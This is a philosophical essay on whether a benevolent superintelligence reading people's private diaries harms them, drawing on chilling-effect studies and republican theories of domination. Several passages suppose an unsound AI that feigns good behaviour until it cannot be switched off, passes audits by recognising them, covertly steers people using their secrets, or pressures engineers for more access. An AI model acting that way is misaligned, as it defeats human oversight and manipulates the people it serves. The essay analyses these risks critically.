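A post on an AI alignment forum gives a different reason to fear being known too well. A request is not manipulative in itself. But if the person asking uses a complete model of the other's mind to phrase the request so that she does exactly what he wants, he seems to have crossed an important line. The post concludes that a sufficiently detailed model of a person threatens her autonomy, and that protection from this threat is a large part of what people mean by privacy. People can normally limit what someone knows about them by limiting contact, but a very capable AI might learn a great deal about someone from harmless conversations, or even from studying a few other people.

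The proposed remedy is to limit the AI's models of people. If engineers could identify which models the AI was using, and it reported their structure honestly, they might restrict the AI to knowing only the physical conditions that keep a person healthy. They could allow a detailed model of someone's mind for a specific purpose, such as finding the cause of her depression, and require the AI to use the limited model for everything else, including planning.

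One participant doubted that people inherently need privacy from "their loving gods", since many Christians seem happy without it. The same participant argued that people in forager societies and rural villages have much less privacy than city dwellers, whose isolation may be making them unhappy. Another replied that people who leave villages for cities often cite the lack of privacy, but noted that these people may not be typical and that an AI need not judge people as neighbours do. Someone else thought that villagers would not want to leave if the village truly understood them.

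The villages are weak evidence either way, because people who leave them are escaping from other people. Even with the observer watching, the diarist could move to a city and meet neighbours who knew nothing about her. The religious believers are a closer comparison, but few of them expect God to answer in ordinary conversation, with words chosen using a full model of their minds.

The threat to autonomy seems to come from the observer acting on what it knows, rather than from the knowledge itself. If it had a perfect model of the diarist but never influenced anything, she would direct her life as much as before. A salesman who knows almost nothing about her, but has a trick that works on nearly everyone, interferes with her autonomy more than this observer does. Another forum reply similarly held that manipulation means pushing people towards something without their knowing it, and that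 coaching someone or curing an addiction is fine if the person explicitly wanted it.

An observer that gives advice, though, can't easily separate knowing from acting. Suppose the diarist asks whether she should visit her sister. The observer predicts a 90% chance that she will go if it first mentions how lonely her sister is, and a 30% chance if it first mentions the long drive. Both points are true and relevant. A friend would start with one of them without thinking about it. The observer knows what effect each opening will have, so it can't choose its words without also choosing how likely she is to go.

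The observer could toss a coin to choose the order of its advice, but that might send her on a miserable visit. It would do better to ask her in advance how she likes to receive advice, or to start with what she has said matters most to her. If she asks how it chose the order, it should tell her. The forum post's limited model would also work, because an adviser that couldn't predict her response couldn't steer her toward it. But the advice would be worse, since the observer might not know that the last visit ended in tears.

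Her religious doubts are a harder case. Suppose the observer can foresee that one book would restore her faith, that another would end it, and that she would later be glad either way. It is supposed to serve her good by her own standards, but the books would change those standards, and her present ones may not favour either outcome. By recommending either book, it would decide what kind of person she became, and she would never have reason to complain. It could instead describe both books and what each might do to her, or recommend neither and let happen whatever would have happened without it.

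None of this influence counts as misuse in the sense defined earlier, because it doesn't harm her or work against her good as she sees it. But if she wants her beliefs to be her own work, she still has a reason to want protection from it. The misuse argument could account for that reason by counting uninvited steering as misuse. A trustworthy observer would then have to be careful about what it says to her as well as to others. With that restriction, steering would give her no reason to stop the observer from reading her diary, though she might still want one fewer reader for her first drafts.

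## Whether a trusted watcher would still change how people behave

If the diarist leaves her doubts out of the diary because it has a reader, or stops looking up things she is curious about, she loses something even though nobody has misused her information. American courts have been reluctant to count this chilling effect as a harm. In *Laird v. Tatum* (1972), people complained that the US Army's data-gathering deterred them from speaking freely, and the Supreme Court rejected their claim because a subjective chill was no substitute for a specific harm. *Chilling Effects* (Penney, 2016) recounts the case and describes many scholars' doubts about the theory. Frederick Schauer, who wrote an early classic statement of the theory, conceded in 1978 that its assumptions about behaviour were probably unprovable. The effect is hard to prove because someone who censors herself leaves no record of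 what she would otherwise have said.

### Why people act differently when watched

Being watched can change what people do through fear of punishment, fear of judgement, self-consciousness, or uncertainty about what will count against them. Suppose the diarist wants to read about people who have left her church, but suspects that someone records which pages she opens. She may fear that the headteacher will find out and end her contract. She may expect no penalty but hate the idea of anyone thinking her disloyal. She may simply feel self-conscious, as people do when a colleague stands behind them while they type. Or she may not know what anyone would make of her reading, and leave the page alone in case it counts against her one day.

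Uncertainty can deter people even when they think the danger is remote, because they gain so little from satisfying idle curiosity. If being questioned about an article would harm a man 5,000 times as much as reading it would benefit him, he does better to skip it whenever he thinks the chance of being questioned is above 1 in 5,000. So he may skip the article even though he sincerely doesn't expect any trouble.

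The trustworthy observer is assumed to harm nobody and tell nobody. People who believe this have no reason to fear punishment or wonder what will count against them, though whether anyone could know it to be true is a separate problem. This conclusion would need qualifying if the observer reported serious crimes. An exception for murder would deter few people from writing in their diaries, but a vague exception for dangerous behaviour would leave people unsure again about what could count against them.

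A trusted observer would remove only part of the diarist's fear of judgement. Her sister and employer can't think less of her for something they never learn, but an observer that understands her diary still forms a view of her. The assumptions about the observer don't rule out self-consciousness. Whether people would stay self-conscious in front of a watcher they trust is a question about human psychology that experiments could in principle answer.

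No study has tested an observer that people knew to be benevolent. Researchers have mostly studied observation by governments, which can punish people, and by simple machines that don't understand what they observe. Any conclusion about a trusted superintelligence is therefore an extrapolation from these studies, some of which support it better than others.

### What people stopped reading after Snowden

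Many people learned from Snowden's disclosures in June 2013 that the American government might be watching what they did online, so researchers could compare behaviour before and after that date. Penney chose 48 English Wikipedia articles that matched terrorism keywords used by the Department of Homeland Security, such as "dirty bomb" and "eco-terrorism". He counted their monthly views from January 2012 to August 2014, more than 81 million in all. Average monthly views fell from 2.78 million before the disclosures to 2.25 million afterwards. Penney reports a fall of 19.5%, though his averages give 19%.

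He then used a regression that allowed for the existing trend in readership. It showed an immediate drop of over 30%, or just under 25% without the article on Hamas, whose readership had soared during the fighting in Gaza in November 2012 and July 2014. It is less clear whether the drop lasted. The monthly trend did not change significantly with the Hamas article included, but without it, a rise of about 41,000 views a month turned into a fall of about 26,000. Leaving out an article that a war had made popular is reasonable, but the evidence for a lasting chill then depends on whether that one article is included. Penney also had no true control group, because the surveillance could affect everyone.

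Penney asked 415 internet users to rate these topics from 1 to 5. They thought reading about the topics was not very likely to get them into trouble with the government, which makes sense because reading an encyclopedia is legal. The average rating was higher, at 2.62, when he asked how likely they would be to avoid a topic if they knew the government was monitoring people online. That is still below the middle of the scale, so the typical rater did not say they were likely to avoid the topic. The pattern fits people who think punishment is improbable but can't rule it out. Penney's study is therefore mainly evidence about punishment and uncertainty, both of which a trusted observer would remove.

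Marthews and Tucker (2015), in *Government Surveillance and Internet Search Behavior*, come closer to separating fear of punishment from fear of judgement. They followed 282 Google search terms through 2013 in the United States and its ten largest trading partners. Close to 6,000 online workers each rated one term on, among other things, how likely it was to get the searcher into trouble with the US government or with a friend. After the disclosures, searches for terms rated above average for risk of trouble with the government fell by roughly 10%. Marthews and Tucker found no such fall when they repeated the analysis with a pretend disclosure date in June 2012, so the time of year does not explain it.

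In the United States, searches for terms that might cause trouble with a friend did not fall significantly. In the other countries they fell by half a point on Google's 100-point index, compared with nearly two points for terms that might cause trouble with the government. In a letter published in Wittes (2014), *Catherine Tucker on Google Trends and NSA Surveillance*, Tucker gave "eating disorder" as an example of a personally sensitive term. The NSA was very unlikely to tell anyone's friends about such a search, so some people abroad may have disliked the thought of anybody seeing it, which would be fear of judgement or self-consciousness. But the effect was small, and the American results don't support this explanation.

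Tucker wrote in her letter that government-sensitive searches in the US fell by about 5%. That figure comes from an earlier stage of the same project, so it isn't a second finding. She also wrote that her coauthor, who ran an advocacy group, had expected an effect and that she had not.

Some searchers may have used another search engine rather than give up their searches. By the end of 2013, DuckDuckGo, which people use for its privacy, had only 0.4% as much traffic as Google. But sensitive searches are also a tiny share of all searches, so people who moved only those could account for some of the fall. These people would have wanted privacy enough to look for it, rather than censoring themselves.

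Survey results are consistent with the traffic data, though people may misreport what they do. Pew Research Center (2015) found that 25% of Americans who knew about the surveillance programmes said they had changed how they used some technology "a great deal" or "somewhat". Asked about more specific steps, 11% said they had avoided search terms that they thought might trigger scrutiny. People who had lost confidence that the programmes served the public interest were among the most likely to have taken such steps. If distrust made people more cautious, trust in a benevolent observer should make them less so, but cautious people may simply be more inclined to distrust governments.

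Elizabeth Stoycheff's 2016 experiment on Facebook users complicates this. She reminded some participants that the NSA monitors online activity and asked whether they would express an opinion on American airstrikes. Among those who had seen the reminder, people who considered the monitoring justified were less willing to speak up when they thought most others disagreed with them, so approving of the watcher did not protect them from conformity. However, a Facebook post, unlike the diarist's private pages, has an audience of friends and acquaintances, and participants may have had those people's disapproval in mind rather than the NSA's.

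The watching in all these cases was also impersonal. In *The Impact of Online Surveillance on Behavior*, Marthews and Tucker (2017) contrast mass surveillance with a police car. A driver who panics at the sight of the car might not care much about mass surveillance, because the car suggests an interest in him. They still think mass surveillance has a meaningful effect. The superintelligent observer would threaten people less than the police car does, but it would watch each of them far more closely than the NSA could. The Snowden studies can't show how people respond to close attention that carries no threat.

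### Watchers that cannot punish

Laboratory experiments can remove the threat by using a machine that has no power over anyone. *People Can Be So Fake* (Calo, 2010) reviews research on how people react to machines that resemble people. In one experiment, participants answered questions from what they took to be a new career guidance program. Half read the questions as text, and half heard them from a talking face on the screen. The experimenters made sure everyone knew the face was simulated and that no human would see the answers. Participants who saw the face still presented themselves more favourably, revealed less, and seemed to skip some personal questions.

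Fear of punishment or of other people's judgement can't easily explain this result. The participants may have felt self-conscious, or reacted to the face as if it were judging them, even though they knew it wasn't. Of the experiments Calo describes, this one is the strongest evidence against the view that people stop minding being watched once the watcher is harmless.

Another experiment shows that people can trust a watcher and still be nervous in front of it. Raoul Rickenberg and Byron Reeves asked people to carry out tasks on websites. Some people had no animated character on the screen, some had one that sat in the corner reading a book, and some had one that appeared to follow everything they did. People with the attentive character were the most anxious and completed fewer tasks than the others, but they also said they trusted the website most. Trusting a website is much less than trusting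 something with one's diary, but the result suggests that self-consciousness may not disappear as trust grows.

Catherine Zanbaka and her colleagues had people do mathematics alone, with another person in the room, or with a projected virtual person. People with company solved easy problems faster, but were slower and less accurate on hard ones. The virtual person had about the same effect as the real one. A woman using her diary to work out what she thinks about her marriage is doing something more like the hard problems. If the finding carries over, being observed might help her keep a daily list of errands but make it harder to write the entries for which she most needs the diary.

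Later work has cast doubt on some of the research Calo relied on. He cites studies in which pictures of eyes led people to pay for coffee more often or to give more money. In one, with 96 volunteers, a photograph of a robot with large eyes raised donations by 30%. In 2017 Stefanie Northover and her colleagues published two meta-analyses, each combining more than two dozen experiments on images of eyes and similar cues. They found no evidence that such cues increased how much people gave or made them more likely to give at all. Those analyses don't cover the talking face or the mathematics problems. But they undermine the idea that the slightest hint of a watcher triggers an automatic response, and the older laboratory studies now need repeating before anyone relies on them heavily.

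#### A machine instead of a person

In a 2014 study, Gale Lucas and her colleagues had a virtual interviewer ask people about their health and mood. Some participants believed a computer was running the interviewer, while others believed a person was. Those who believed it was a computer reported less fear of disclosing things, made less effort to manage the impression they gave, and showed their sadness more openly.

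This result is compatible with the career guidance result because the two experiments made different comparisons. One found that a machine with a face inhibited people more than a machine that used only text. The other found that the same face inhibited people less when a computer was behind it than when a person was. Both results could hold for the observer, so people might be more open with it than with a human reader, and more open still if it had no face or voice.

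Roshni Raveendhran and Nathanael Fast (2021) found a similar preference in research on tracking at work. People were more willing to accept tracking of their behaviour by technology alone than by humans. They expected less negative judgement from the technology and therefore felt freer. This is direct evidence about fear of judgement, and it seems to suggest that a superintelligent observer would inhibit people less than a human one. But people probably expect little judgement from tracking systems because they think the systems have no opinions. Once they realized that a superintelligence understood their diaries better than a friend would, they might feel as they do in front of a perceptive person.

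Rachel Schlund and Emily Zitek (2024) found that people can respond worse to being monitored by an algorithm than by a person. They ran four experiments with 107, 157, 117 and 814 participants, who recalled being monitored, generated ideas while an algorithm or a person supposedly assessed them, or imagined working in a call centre. Participants under algorithmic monitoring generally felt they had less autonomy than those monitored by a person, and they criticized the monitoring more. When they had to generate ideas, they also performed worse. In the experiments that asked about resistance, they said they were more inclined to resist.

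These results conflict with Raveendhran and Fast's, since one set of participants felt freer under a machine and the other felt less free. The purpose of the watching may explain some of the difference. In Schlund and Zitek's call-centre experiment, participants minded the algorithm less if its purpose was to help them develop rather than to evaluate them. A benevolent observer is more like the helpful version because it doesn't rank the diarist or decide whether she keeps her job, so she would probably mind it less than an employer's software. But those participants only imagined the job, and although they objected less when the purpose was kinder, this doesn't show that people lose nothing by being watched.

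#### Conforming to whom?

Legal thinking about chilling effects has usually centred on punishment. Penney's *Chilling Effects* (2025) offers a theory based on conformity. Citizen Lab's *Chilling Effects in the Digital Age* (2026) reports his view that self-censorship in response to perceived threats is "deeply ingrained in our psychology". A trusted observer poses no threat, so on that view it should chill people much less than a government does. Conformity may be harder to get rid of, because people also conform to others whom they like and have no reason to fear.

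Schneier worries that people watched by a disapproving majority will stop trying new ways of living. A discreet observer would tell the majority nothing, so the majority couldn't exert that pressure. If people conformed to the observer itself, they would be conforming to their own standards, because it judges their lives by those standards. The diarist, who wants to be a patient sister, might find it easier to be patient while observed, much as a man who wants to get fit trains harder when his coach is there.

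She might welcome that on most days. But she is unsure of her faith and may be about to abandon some of her standards. If being watched makes her more careful to act as a believer should, it could keep her in a religion she would otherwise have left. An observer that understood her would not want this, and could tell her that it had no stake in whether she stayed. The experiments on self-consciousness don't settle whether she could then forget she was being watched.

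### Whether people get used to it

An experiment lasts about an hour, but someone living with the observer would have decades to get used to it. Calo considers whether people will adjust to humanlike machines as the rich adjusted to servants, and says the limited evidence suggests the effects do not wear off. The ACLU of Texas, a civil liberties group, published an essay that calls this evidence thin because it comes from two studies.

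The essay predicts that people will adjust to any machine that can't affect their lives. Its main example is the roadside sign that shows drivers their speed. Drivers slow down when they see it, even though it keeps no record and reports nobody. The essay argues that people fear consequences, not scrutiny, so the signs should lose their effect as drivers come to feel that nothing follows, just as pupils learn to ignore a teacher who shouts but never punishes them. This prediction applies the misuse argument to behaviour. The author admits not knowing whether the signs do become less effective. If they don't, the reason might be that they remind drivers of police who could be nearby.

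How people behave in front of servants is doubtful evidence of how they would behave in front of a superintelligence. According to the essay, people have often behaved brazenly in front of servants and others they have power over because there were no consequences. But an employer who undressed in front of his valet may also have cared very little what the valet thought. People would have no power over a superintelligence and would probably respect its opinion, so they would lack this reason to feel at ease.

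The best evidence on how people respond to long-term surveillance comes from a Finnish study published in 2012. Antti Oulasvirta and his colleagues put cameras and microphones in ten volunteer households and logged their use of computers, phones and televisions. After six months, the residents said they had felt annoyed and anxious, and some had at times been furious. But most had grown used to the recording, partly by changing their habits, such as covering up in front of the cameras or taking private business elsewhere.

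The researchers had no reason to punish anyone and had promised to protect the recordings, so these households came closer to living with a trusted watcher than Wikipedia's readers did. The residents' discomfort probably came mostly from self-consciousness and fear of judgement. The study included too few households, all of them volunteers, to show how common such reactions would be. It may well understate them, because people who hate the idea of cameras at home would not have signed up. The residents could also get privacy by leaving the house, which would not work if the observer saw everywhere.

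People who get used to being watched may behave as they did before, or they may have changed their behavior and stopped noticing the change. For example, two women might each have kept a diary under the observer for five years and no longer notice that it is there. One still writes as she did before, while the other stopped writing about her marriage in the first month and no longer thinks of doing so. Both would truthfully tell a researcher that the observer causes them no stress, so a study that measured only discomfort would count the second woman as a success. To detect the difference between them, the researcher would have to compare what they write now with what they wrote before they had a reader, or with what they would write in a notebook they knew the observer couldn't read.

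Children born after the observer arrived would have no diaries from before its arrival to compare with later ones. They might grow up at ease with it, or they might share an inhibition that nobody could detect because everyone had it.

### Whether being watched makes people better

Being watched can also change behaviour for the better. Calo mentions research in which security cameras made people more helpful, and most people would be glad if the observer made bullies hesitate. The philosopher Emrys Westacott asks in *Does Surveillance Make Us Morally Better?* whether watching people improves their character as well as their conduct. Schneier (2010) reprinted the essay's conclusion in *Surveillance and Morality*.

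Westacott thinks the moral effect of surveillance depends on the circumstances. It can keep people in line until good behavior becomes a habit, but it can also hinder moral development by obscuring the ideal of doing right for its own sake. In his ideal college, the students want to learn, so nobody needs to watch them for cheating. In his ideal society, people pay their taxes as cheerfully as the dues of a club they love. He accepts that both are utopian but thinks they can still guide people. He fears that as surveillance spreads, conscience will become no more than an inner voice warning that somebody may be watching.

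Readers of Schneier's blog drew on Soviet life to judge whether surveillance weakens conscience. One who had stayed with Soviet citizens in 1988 thought their consciences were intact, while another who had met several emigrants thought they had no conscience. These impressions prove very little, and the Soviet authorities, unlike a benevolent watcher, punished people for what they discovered.

A trustworthy observer does not punish or reward people, which removes much of the reason for Westacott's fear. A man who returns a lost wallet while the observer watches avoids no penalty and earns no reward, so he may be acting on his conscience as much as if he were alone. The remaining danger is that he returns it to win the observer's good opinion. That is not a terrible motive, and children often learn to be honest to please their parents before they care about honesty for its own sake. But children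 eventually get to act without their parents watching, and adults under this observer never would.

Being watched could also make it harder for people to know what they are like. Suppose half of all people are honest and return a lost wallet 95% of the time, whether or not they are watched. The others return it 30% of the time when they are alone and 90% of the time when they are watched, because they want to look good. If a man who isn't sure which kind he is returns a wallet when he is alone, his estimate that he is honest should rise from 50% to 76%. If he returns it while the observer watches, his estimate should rise only to 51%. The observer may know his motives and could tell him if he asked, but then he would be relying on its word for something he could once have found out for himself.

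These figures apply only if people still want to look good to a watcher that never acts on what it sees, which nobody has tested. If people came to ignore the observer, they would be as honest or dishonest as before, and returning a wallet would be just as good evidence of honesty. Otherwise, someone who wanted to do right with nobody watching would lose the chance, even though the observer thought well of her for wanting it.

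## Living under an observer that could do harm and does not

Even if the diarist stopped noticing the observer and it never harmed her, it could harm her whenever it chose. In *Friendly AI will still be our master*, Sparrow (2023) gives two reasons not to want to live like that: people who need luck to survive may run out of it, and people who are subject to a superior's will are slaves even while they are lucky. The second reason, unlike the first, would hold even if everyone knew for certain that the observer was good.

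### A kind master

The complaint about slavery comes from the republican tradition in political philosophy, which goes back to ancient Rome. Philip Pettit is its leading modern defender. In an interview with the online magazine Persuasion, he recalled the Roman image of a slave with a kind master. The slave might do as he likes all his life, but he is still unfree because he needs his master's permission.

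Under Pettit's 1997 definition, one person dominates another to the extent that they can interfere, on an arbitrary basis, in choices the other is in a position to make. Interference is arbitrary if nothing forces the interferer to respect the other person's interests as that person understands them. *Digital Domination* (2025) applies the idea to AI, using Pettit's 1996 wording, "with impunity and at will". By 2012, Pettit was defining domination as a power to interfere that the person subject to it does not control.

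Roberts (2019), in *Privacy in the republic*, explains control with the example of a man called Smith who is trying to give up smoking. Smith tells his friends to take away any cigarette they see in his mouth. When one of them, Brown, does this, he interferes with Smith, perhaps several times a day, but doesn't dominate him, because Brown is following Smith's instructions and would stop if Smith seriously withdrew them.

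Citizens can't individually instruct a government, so Pettit asks instead that they be able to contest its decisions more or less effectively. Sparrow says power is compatible with freedom only when it is "hostage to reason", which means that a government has to justify itself in terms citizens accept and give way if they remain unconvinced. Citizens can overthrow it as a last resort.

A benevolent superintelligence might listen to people more carefully than any parliament does, but they couldn't stop it if it failed to convince them. *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* (2026) points out that republicans usually respond to domination by reforming institutions, for example by narrowing an official's powers or replacing them. Such reforms wouldn't remove domination that comes from the gap in ability itself. It is also unclear what contesting a decision would mean when the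 decision-maker far outperforms its critics. If the diarist complained, the observer would probably know her arguments before she did, and it could produce a persuasive answer whether or not she was right.

Some philosophers deny that an unused power makes people less free. Shnayderman, in *Liberal vs. Republican Notions of Freedom*, contrasts Pettit with Ian Carter and Matthew Kramer, who hold that freedom is simply the absence of interference. On their view, the diarist has little to complain about if the observer leaves her alone and is sure to keep doing so.

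Other critics think the republican standard is impossible to meet. Any five neighbours could overpower the diarist if they all wanted to, so perhaps nobody is ever free in Pettit's sense. *Preserving Republican Freedom* (Lovett and Pettit 2019) defends the ideal against a critic called Simpson. Whether or not the neighbours make the diarist unfree, the observer is a clearer case. The neighbours would have to find one another, agree on a plan and get past the police, while the observer is a single agent that nobody could stop.

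### What secrets add to power

A superintelligence could lock the diarist in her house without reading a word she wrote. So it isn't obvious that reading her diary gives it any power it lacked before.

Roberts thinks that knowledge of a person is itself a source of power over them. Pettit says someone can interfere in a person's choice by removing an option, replacing it with a worse one, or misrepresenting it. Roberts describes a database on which large British construction companies had listed 3,200 workers they regarded as troublemakers. An employer who consulted it could remove a worker's option of a job, and the worker might never learn why. In another of Roberts's examples, someone who has read an email in which you say you are afraid of Smith can keep you away from a party just by mentioning that Smith may be there.

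Roberts holds that a stranger who sees someone's embarrassing browsing history gains power over that person, even if the stranger is benevolent and never uses the information, and the person never finds out. This gives a new explanation of what the perfect voyeur does wrong. He does no harm with what he sees, but his victim now depends on his goodwill. The explanation works better for some secrets than for others. A man who has read about the diarist's drinking could ruin her, while a man who has watched her sing in her kitchen has gained hardly any power over her.

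David Archard, whom Roberts quotes, thinks that if a woman can't act merely because others know her secrets, and not because she fears what they will do with them, the fault lies in her weak personality. Roberts replies with evidence that anxiety about privacy is normal. In a survey for a British government committee that reported in 1972, people ranked privacy first among seven social or civil rights. But a diarist who trusted the observer completely would not have this anxiety, so the survey doesn't help much here. Roberts's main argument doesn't depend on the survey, since he thinks people can lose freedom without feeling or even knowing it.

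The observer would have no use for blackmail or a blacklist, because it could get its way by force, but the diary would let it interfere without anyone noticing. If it locked the diarist in, she and her neighbours would know and could protest. If it instead used her diary to keep her at the church school, it might mention her pension on a day when she felt old, and a former colleague's long search for work on a day when she felt brave. She would think she had made up her own mind. Thousands of teachers who heard the same two remarks might compare notes and become suspicious, but an observer that had read all their diaries could choose different remarks for each of them. People can't contest interference that they can't detect, so knowing their secrets makes the observer's power both greater and harder to check.

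*Domination and Subordination* (Pettit, 2026) explains domination by starting from single choices, each a set of options that a person can take or leave as she wishes. One of the diarist's choices is whether to write a page that nobody else will read. An observer that reads everything removes this option, and if it reads covertly, she still believes she has it. Unless she controls the reading, the observer is therefore already interfering in this choice, beyond merely having the power to do so.

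### A system that cannot want harm

A slave is at the mercy of even a kind master, who may turn cruel after a bad harvest. The observer's aims are stable, and perhaps its designers could go further and build one that is incapable of wanting to harm anyone. It would be strange to say that people lived at the mercy of such a system.

Sparrow admits that this case pushes republican intuitions to their limits. He distinguishes a system that will never want to harm people from one that cannot want to. He thinks people remain unfree under the first, because it could still harm them if it wanted to. He seems to accept that their freedom might survive under the second, but he has three doubts. Something with such limits on its desires might not be an agent, and so might not be truly intelligent. People probably couldn't impose the limits on a superintelligence. A system with fixed motives might also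 hold on to an idea of people's interests that they no longer shared.

In *Freedom, AI and God*, Luck (2024) answers the doubt that a system incapable of wanting to do harm could be an agent. Most people are incapable of genuinely wanting to torture a child for fun, and nobody thinks this makes them any less agents. Theologians say something similar about God, who on many accounts cannot want anything immoral. Luck's answer is convincing. Sparrow can still doubt that anyone could build such a system correctly, but that doubt is about whether people would be lucky enough to get one, not whether living under it would be slavery.

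However, an observer that could not want to harm the diarist could still be outside her control. Pettit counts it as domination when someone acts on their own interpretation of another person's interests and dismisses that person's interpretation as inferior. The observer might be sure that it understood the diarist's good better than she did. It would come closer to meeting Pettit's standard if it could not want to keep reading after she told it to stop. She would then control its reading roughly as Smith controls his friends.

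A strict republican could object that the diarist still relies on the observer's mind and not on any strength of her own. But citizens who can overthrow a government also rely on other minds, such as those of the many soldiers who would refuse to fire on a crowd. Their position is safer because a great many soldiers would have to change their minds at once. The diarist would be relying on a single mind, so how well it was designed would matter a great deal.

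In his main criticism of Sparrow, Luck accepts that a friendly superintelligence would dominate people, but argues that the same reasoning implies that nobody should want God to exist, since people could not overthrow God either. It would also be a reason to hope that no advanced and benevolent aliens exist, which Luck finds suspect. To avoid these conclusions, he denies that people should want to be as free as possible. He imagines a future in which humanity, corrupted by luxury, decides to attack every alien civilization that might become a rival. Luck prefers a superintelligence that could act against human interests, because it would prevent the attacks, whereas one that could not would let them happen. He concludes that people should want "optimal" freedom, which leaves room for a dominator that interferes only when it is right to do so.

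Whether a superintelligence should stop a war is a different question from whether it should read a diary. Luck also treats domination as a harm that large benefits can outweigh, so the argument could justify accepting the observer without showing that people lose nothing by accepting it.

One of Luck's own examples favours privacy. The philosopher Anca Gheaus argues that parents should have some dominating power over their children, because children brought up without it would lose care and intimacy they need. But she adds that parents should provide these in the least dominating way. By that standard, an observer that could prevent the war without reading the diary should not read it.

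### Whether privacy would reduce the domination or hide it

Suppose the observer announces that it will no longer read diaries, although it could start again whenever it liked. Pettit compares this sort of freedom to that of a horse whose rider lets it wander but holds the bridle. On the access account, the diarist has her privacy back, but she lacks what Mainz and Uhrenfeldt called Republican Control because the observer can still read her diary.

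This kind of privacy might make her feel freer than she is. Sparrow borrows a test from Pettit, who says that people free from domination can look one another in the eye without bowing and scraping. Sparrow expects people to fail this test with a superintelligence and to try to please it as dogs and cats try to please their owners. A few private pages might let the diarist stop trying to please it, at least while she was writing, and that would be valuable. But the observer would be as powerful as before, and people who felt comfortable might stop asking for limits on it.

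If the observer really couldn't open the notebook, its power over her would shrink a little. Pettit thinks people can be more or less free from domination, depending on how intense it is and how many choices it covers. The observer could still openly lock her in, or threaten her until she handed over the notebook, but it would know less about how to steer her without her noticing.

Privacy could be more useful while people could still switch the observer off. Roberts argues that citizens need to talk in private before they can argue effectively in public, and that they control power by taking part in public decisions. Engineers who suspected a fault in the observer would want to discuss it where the observer couldn't hear. If it heard everything, it could prepare its defence before they had finished describing the fault. Once nobody could switch it off, such meetings would achieve very little.

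### Being trustworthy and being known to be trustworthy

The objection from domination grants that the observer means well. People who could not be sure of that would have a more ordinary worry.

Two observers could behave perfectly for thirty years, one because it means well and the other because it is waiting until nobody can switch it off. A diarist who lives under the first has a trustworthy observer, but she has seen nothing that distinguishes it from the second. Asking won't help her, because both would say they mean well.

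Her worry is about misuse, so it doesn't challenge the first premise of the misuse argument, that privacy matters only because others may misuse what they learn. It makes the second premise, that the observer never misuses anything, hard to rely on outside the thought experiment. People would have to decide whether to accept an observer without knowing whether it would misuse what it learned.

How sure would they need to be? Let *B* be what the diarist gains from observation if the observer is sound, *L* what she loses if it is not, and *p* the chance that it is not. If refusing observation counts as zero, accepting it is worth

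(1 − *p*)*B* − *pL*,

which is positive only if *p* is less than *B*/(*B* + *L*). If *B* is 1 and *L* is 99, she should refuse whenever the chance of unsoundness is above 1%. At half a percent, accepting is worth 0.995 minus 0.495, or 0.5. At 2% it is worth 0.98 minus 1.98, which is a loss of 1.

People's answers would differ because they have different things to lose. A man whose diary records the weather might put *L* at 9 and accept up to a 10% chance of unsoundness, while a dissident who put it at 999 would accept at most 0.1%. The gain should include only the benefit of observation beyond what the alternatives provide. Suppose the diarist could get nine tenths of the benefit by showing the observer only the entries she chose, and that the remaining entries account for half of the possible loss. Letting it read those as well would gain her 0.1 and risk 49.5, so she should do so only if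 the chance of unsoundness were below about 0.2%.

It would be hard to show that the chance of unsoundness was that low. Testers can catch an AI system misbehaving, but they can't yet establish that it is sound, because they don't know how many failures they have missed.

People learn little from an observer passing an audit if an unsound observer would probably pass it too. Suppose they initially think there is a 10% chance that the observer is unsound. A sound observer always passes the audit, and an unsound one passes 80% of the time because it usually recognizes that it is being audited. If the observer passes, the chance that it is unsound falls only from 10% to 8.2%. For a pass to lower that chance to 1%, the audit would have to expose about 91% of unsound observers.

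It might be worth waiting for better audits, since the diarist can reverse a refusal later but can't undo what the observer has learned about her. Suppose the chance that the observer is unsound has already fallen to 0.8%, so that accepting today is worth 0.2. If she waited a year, she would lose 5% of the gain, but by then a new audit could expose three quarters of unsound observers without failing any sound ones. If she accepts only an observer that passes, waiting is worth about 0.74. So she may do better to refuse for now, even though the risk is already below her limit.

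### Records that outlast the observer

The observer's records could be dangerous even if the observer itself never failed. When it is shut down, its files may pass to a successor with different aims. A thief may copy them. Engineers may also update the system, and the new version may have all of the old one's memories but a slightly different character.

The thought experiment assumes that the observer is competent enough to prevent theft, but people deciding whether to accept a real system couldn't assume this. Khawaja (2024), who works for a hospital billing company, reports in *Push Back Harder* that hackers had hit six of the company's clients, and that at least two hospitals stopped admitting patients for an extended period. In one of the attacks, hackers stole data on 617,000 people, who were exposed even if their doctors were trustworthy.

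*Is AI Safety dropping the ball on privacy?*, a post on an AI forum, argues that data is extremely hard to delete once it has left someone's own machine. Companies may keep copies to comply with the law, or lose track of them in systems that their own developers don't fully understand. One reader objected that European law lets people request deletion, but that helps only if the company knows where its copies are.

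Small risks add up when records last for decades. If the observer's records have a 0.1% chance each year of falling into the wrong hands, the chance is just under 1% over ten years and about 4.9% over fifty. Most diary entries become less useful over the same period. An entry about the diarist's drinking helps the observer plan her walk home this month, but in thirty years it may help only someone who wants to embarrass her. An observer that acted for her good would therefore forget many things soon after using them, in case something worse replaced it.

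### When a closed diary would make a difference

The calculation with *B* and *L* can exaggerate the value of privacy. *L* should include only the harm that happens because the observer has seen people's private information. A superintelligence that wanted to kill everyone could presumably do so without that information, and the same forum post concedes that data privacy doesn't help much in that case.

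Suppose there is a 5% chance that the observer is unsound. This includes a 4.5% chance that it is thoroughly hostile, in which case the diarist loses just as much whether or not it has read her diary. There is also a 0.5% chance that it fails in some more limited way, in which case she loses 99 by having let it read the diary. Accepting observation is then worth 0.95 minus 0.495, or about 0.46, so she should accept even though the total chance of unsoundness is five times her original limit. If the chance of a limited failure were 2% instead, and the chance of hostility 3%, she would expect to lose about 1 by accepting.

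Privacy therefore works as insurance against partial failures. A thief might copy the observer's files even if the observer itself remained well-meaning. An update might leave the observer slightly too loyal to the company that made it, or slightly too eager for people to be religious. Or it might turn against people while it was still too weak to do without them. It would then have to persuade an engineer to give it more access, or frighten an official into silence, and knowing their secrets would greatly help it do so.

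The forum post is mainly about persuasion, since more data gives a manipulator a better model of its victim. A reader who had worked on targeted advertising replied that most people fall into groups and that a strategy that suits the group usually works on the individual, so keeping one's own data private achieves little unless similar people do the same. Roberts also thinks that people can secure privacy only together. If 99 out of 100 teachers hand over their diaries, the observer can learn from them how to persuade a teacher, and the last teacher can hide only what is particular to her, such as a quarrel with her sister.

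## What people would want on full reflection

Most of the diarist's reasons to be wary of a powerful observer come from not knowing what it will do. If she were certain that it meant well and always would, understood everything it could do for her, and had years to think it over, she might still want the diary closed, or she might decide that the wish had been a mistake.

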